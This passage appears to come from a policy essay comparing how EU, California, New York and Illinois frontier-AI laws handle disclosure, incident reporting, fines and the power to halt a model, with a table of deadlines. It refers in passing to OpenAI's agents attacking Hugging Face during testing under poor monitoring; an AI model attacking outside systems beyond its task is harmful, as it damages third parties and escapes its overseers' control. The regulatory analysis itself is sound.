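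California, New York and Illinois rely on disclosure. California's law, SB 53, has applied since January 2026. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, sets a 72-hour deadline for reporting serious incidents (The Paypers, 2026, *New York RAISE Act*). Illinois will impose similar duties from the start of 2027. According to *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (Morrison Foerster, 2026), it is also the first state to require yearly independent audits of large frontier developers, beginning in 2028.

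| | What developers must disclose | What officials can stop | How fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU | A safety framework and a report on each model, some of it only to the regulator, and serious incidents | The supply of a general-purpose model in the EU | No fixed deadline, and the developer normally gets at least ten working days to respond |
| California | A public safety framework, and critical incidents within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Nothing under the disclosure duties, so the state would have to ask a court | Depends on the court |
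| New York, from 2027 | A public safety framework, and critical incidents within 72 hours | As in California | Depends on the court |
| Illinois, from 2027 | Similar duties, with independent audits from 2028 | As in California | Depends on the court |

The Commission can skip the ten days in an urgent case if it hears the developer soon afterwards, much like the American exception for emergencies. In practice, the Commission may move slowly. If it opens formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic in December, about five months will have passed since OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, and an investigation doesn't stop anything by itself.

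The Commission's power over the market may also not have covered that attack, which happened during testing. Some lawyers argue that the AI Act's research exemption covers such tests.

The states' reporting deadlines would not have stopped the attack either. They run from the time a developer discovers an incident, and OpenAI traced the attack to its agents on 20 July. If the attack counted as a critical incident, a report would have been due by 23 July under New York's limit and by 4 August under California's, but the worst of the attack was over by 13 July. Prompt reports can help prevent the next incident. An audit might have found the poor monitoring beforehand, though a yearly audit can easily miss a fault that appears in May and causes harm in July.

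The three states therefore risk wrongful inaction more than wrongful intervention. Their laws can waste developers' time, but they can't take a good model off the market. The laws also put little pressure on a large company. New York's fine for a first violation is at most $1 million. A developer that would lose $50 million a day by delaying a release would lose more than that in half an hour.

The EU runs a greater risk of wrongful intervention than the states do, because it can remove a model and its fines are large. For a company with yearly sales of $30 billion, a fine of 3 per cent is $900 million, as much as 18 days of delay would cost at the same rate. Developers may hold back harmless models to avoid such a fine. Google similarly delayed its Bard chatbot under Europe's privacy rules in 2023, releasing it in the EU about four months later than in the United States. But the EU also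 risks acting too late against a danger that moves fast or arises during testing.

A state that wanted to close this gap could borrow from the mining law. Officials could stop a test or release at once if it put lives in immediate danger. The developer could get an answer to its objections within five days, and the order would expire after 30 days unless officials defended it at a public hearing. Some orders would be mistakes, but without a hearing, each would delay the developer by about a month at most.
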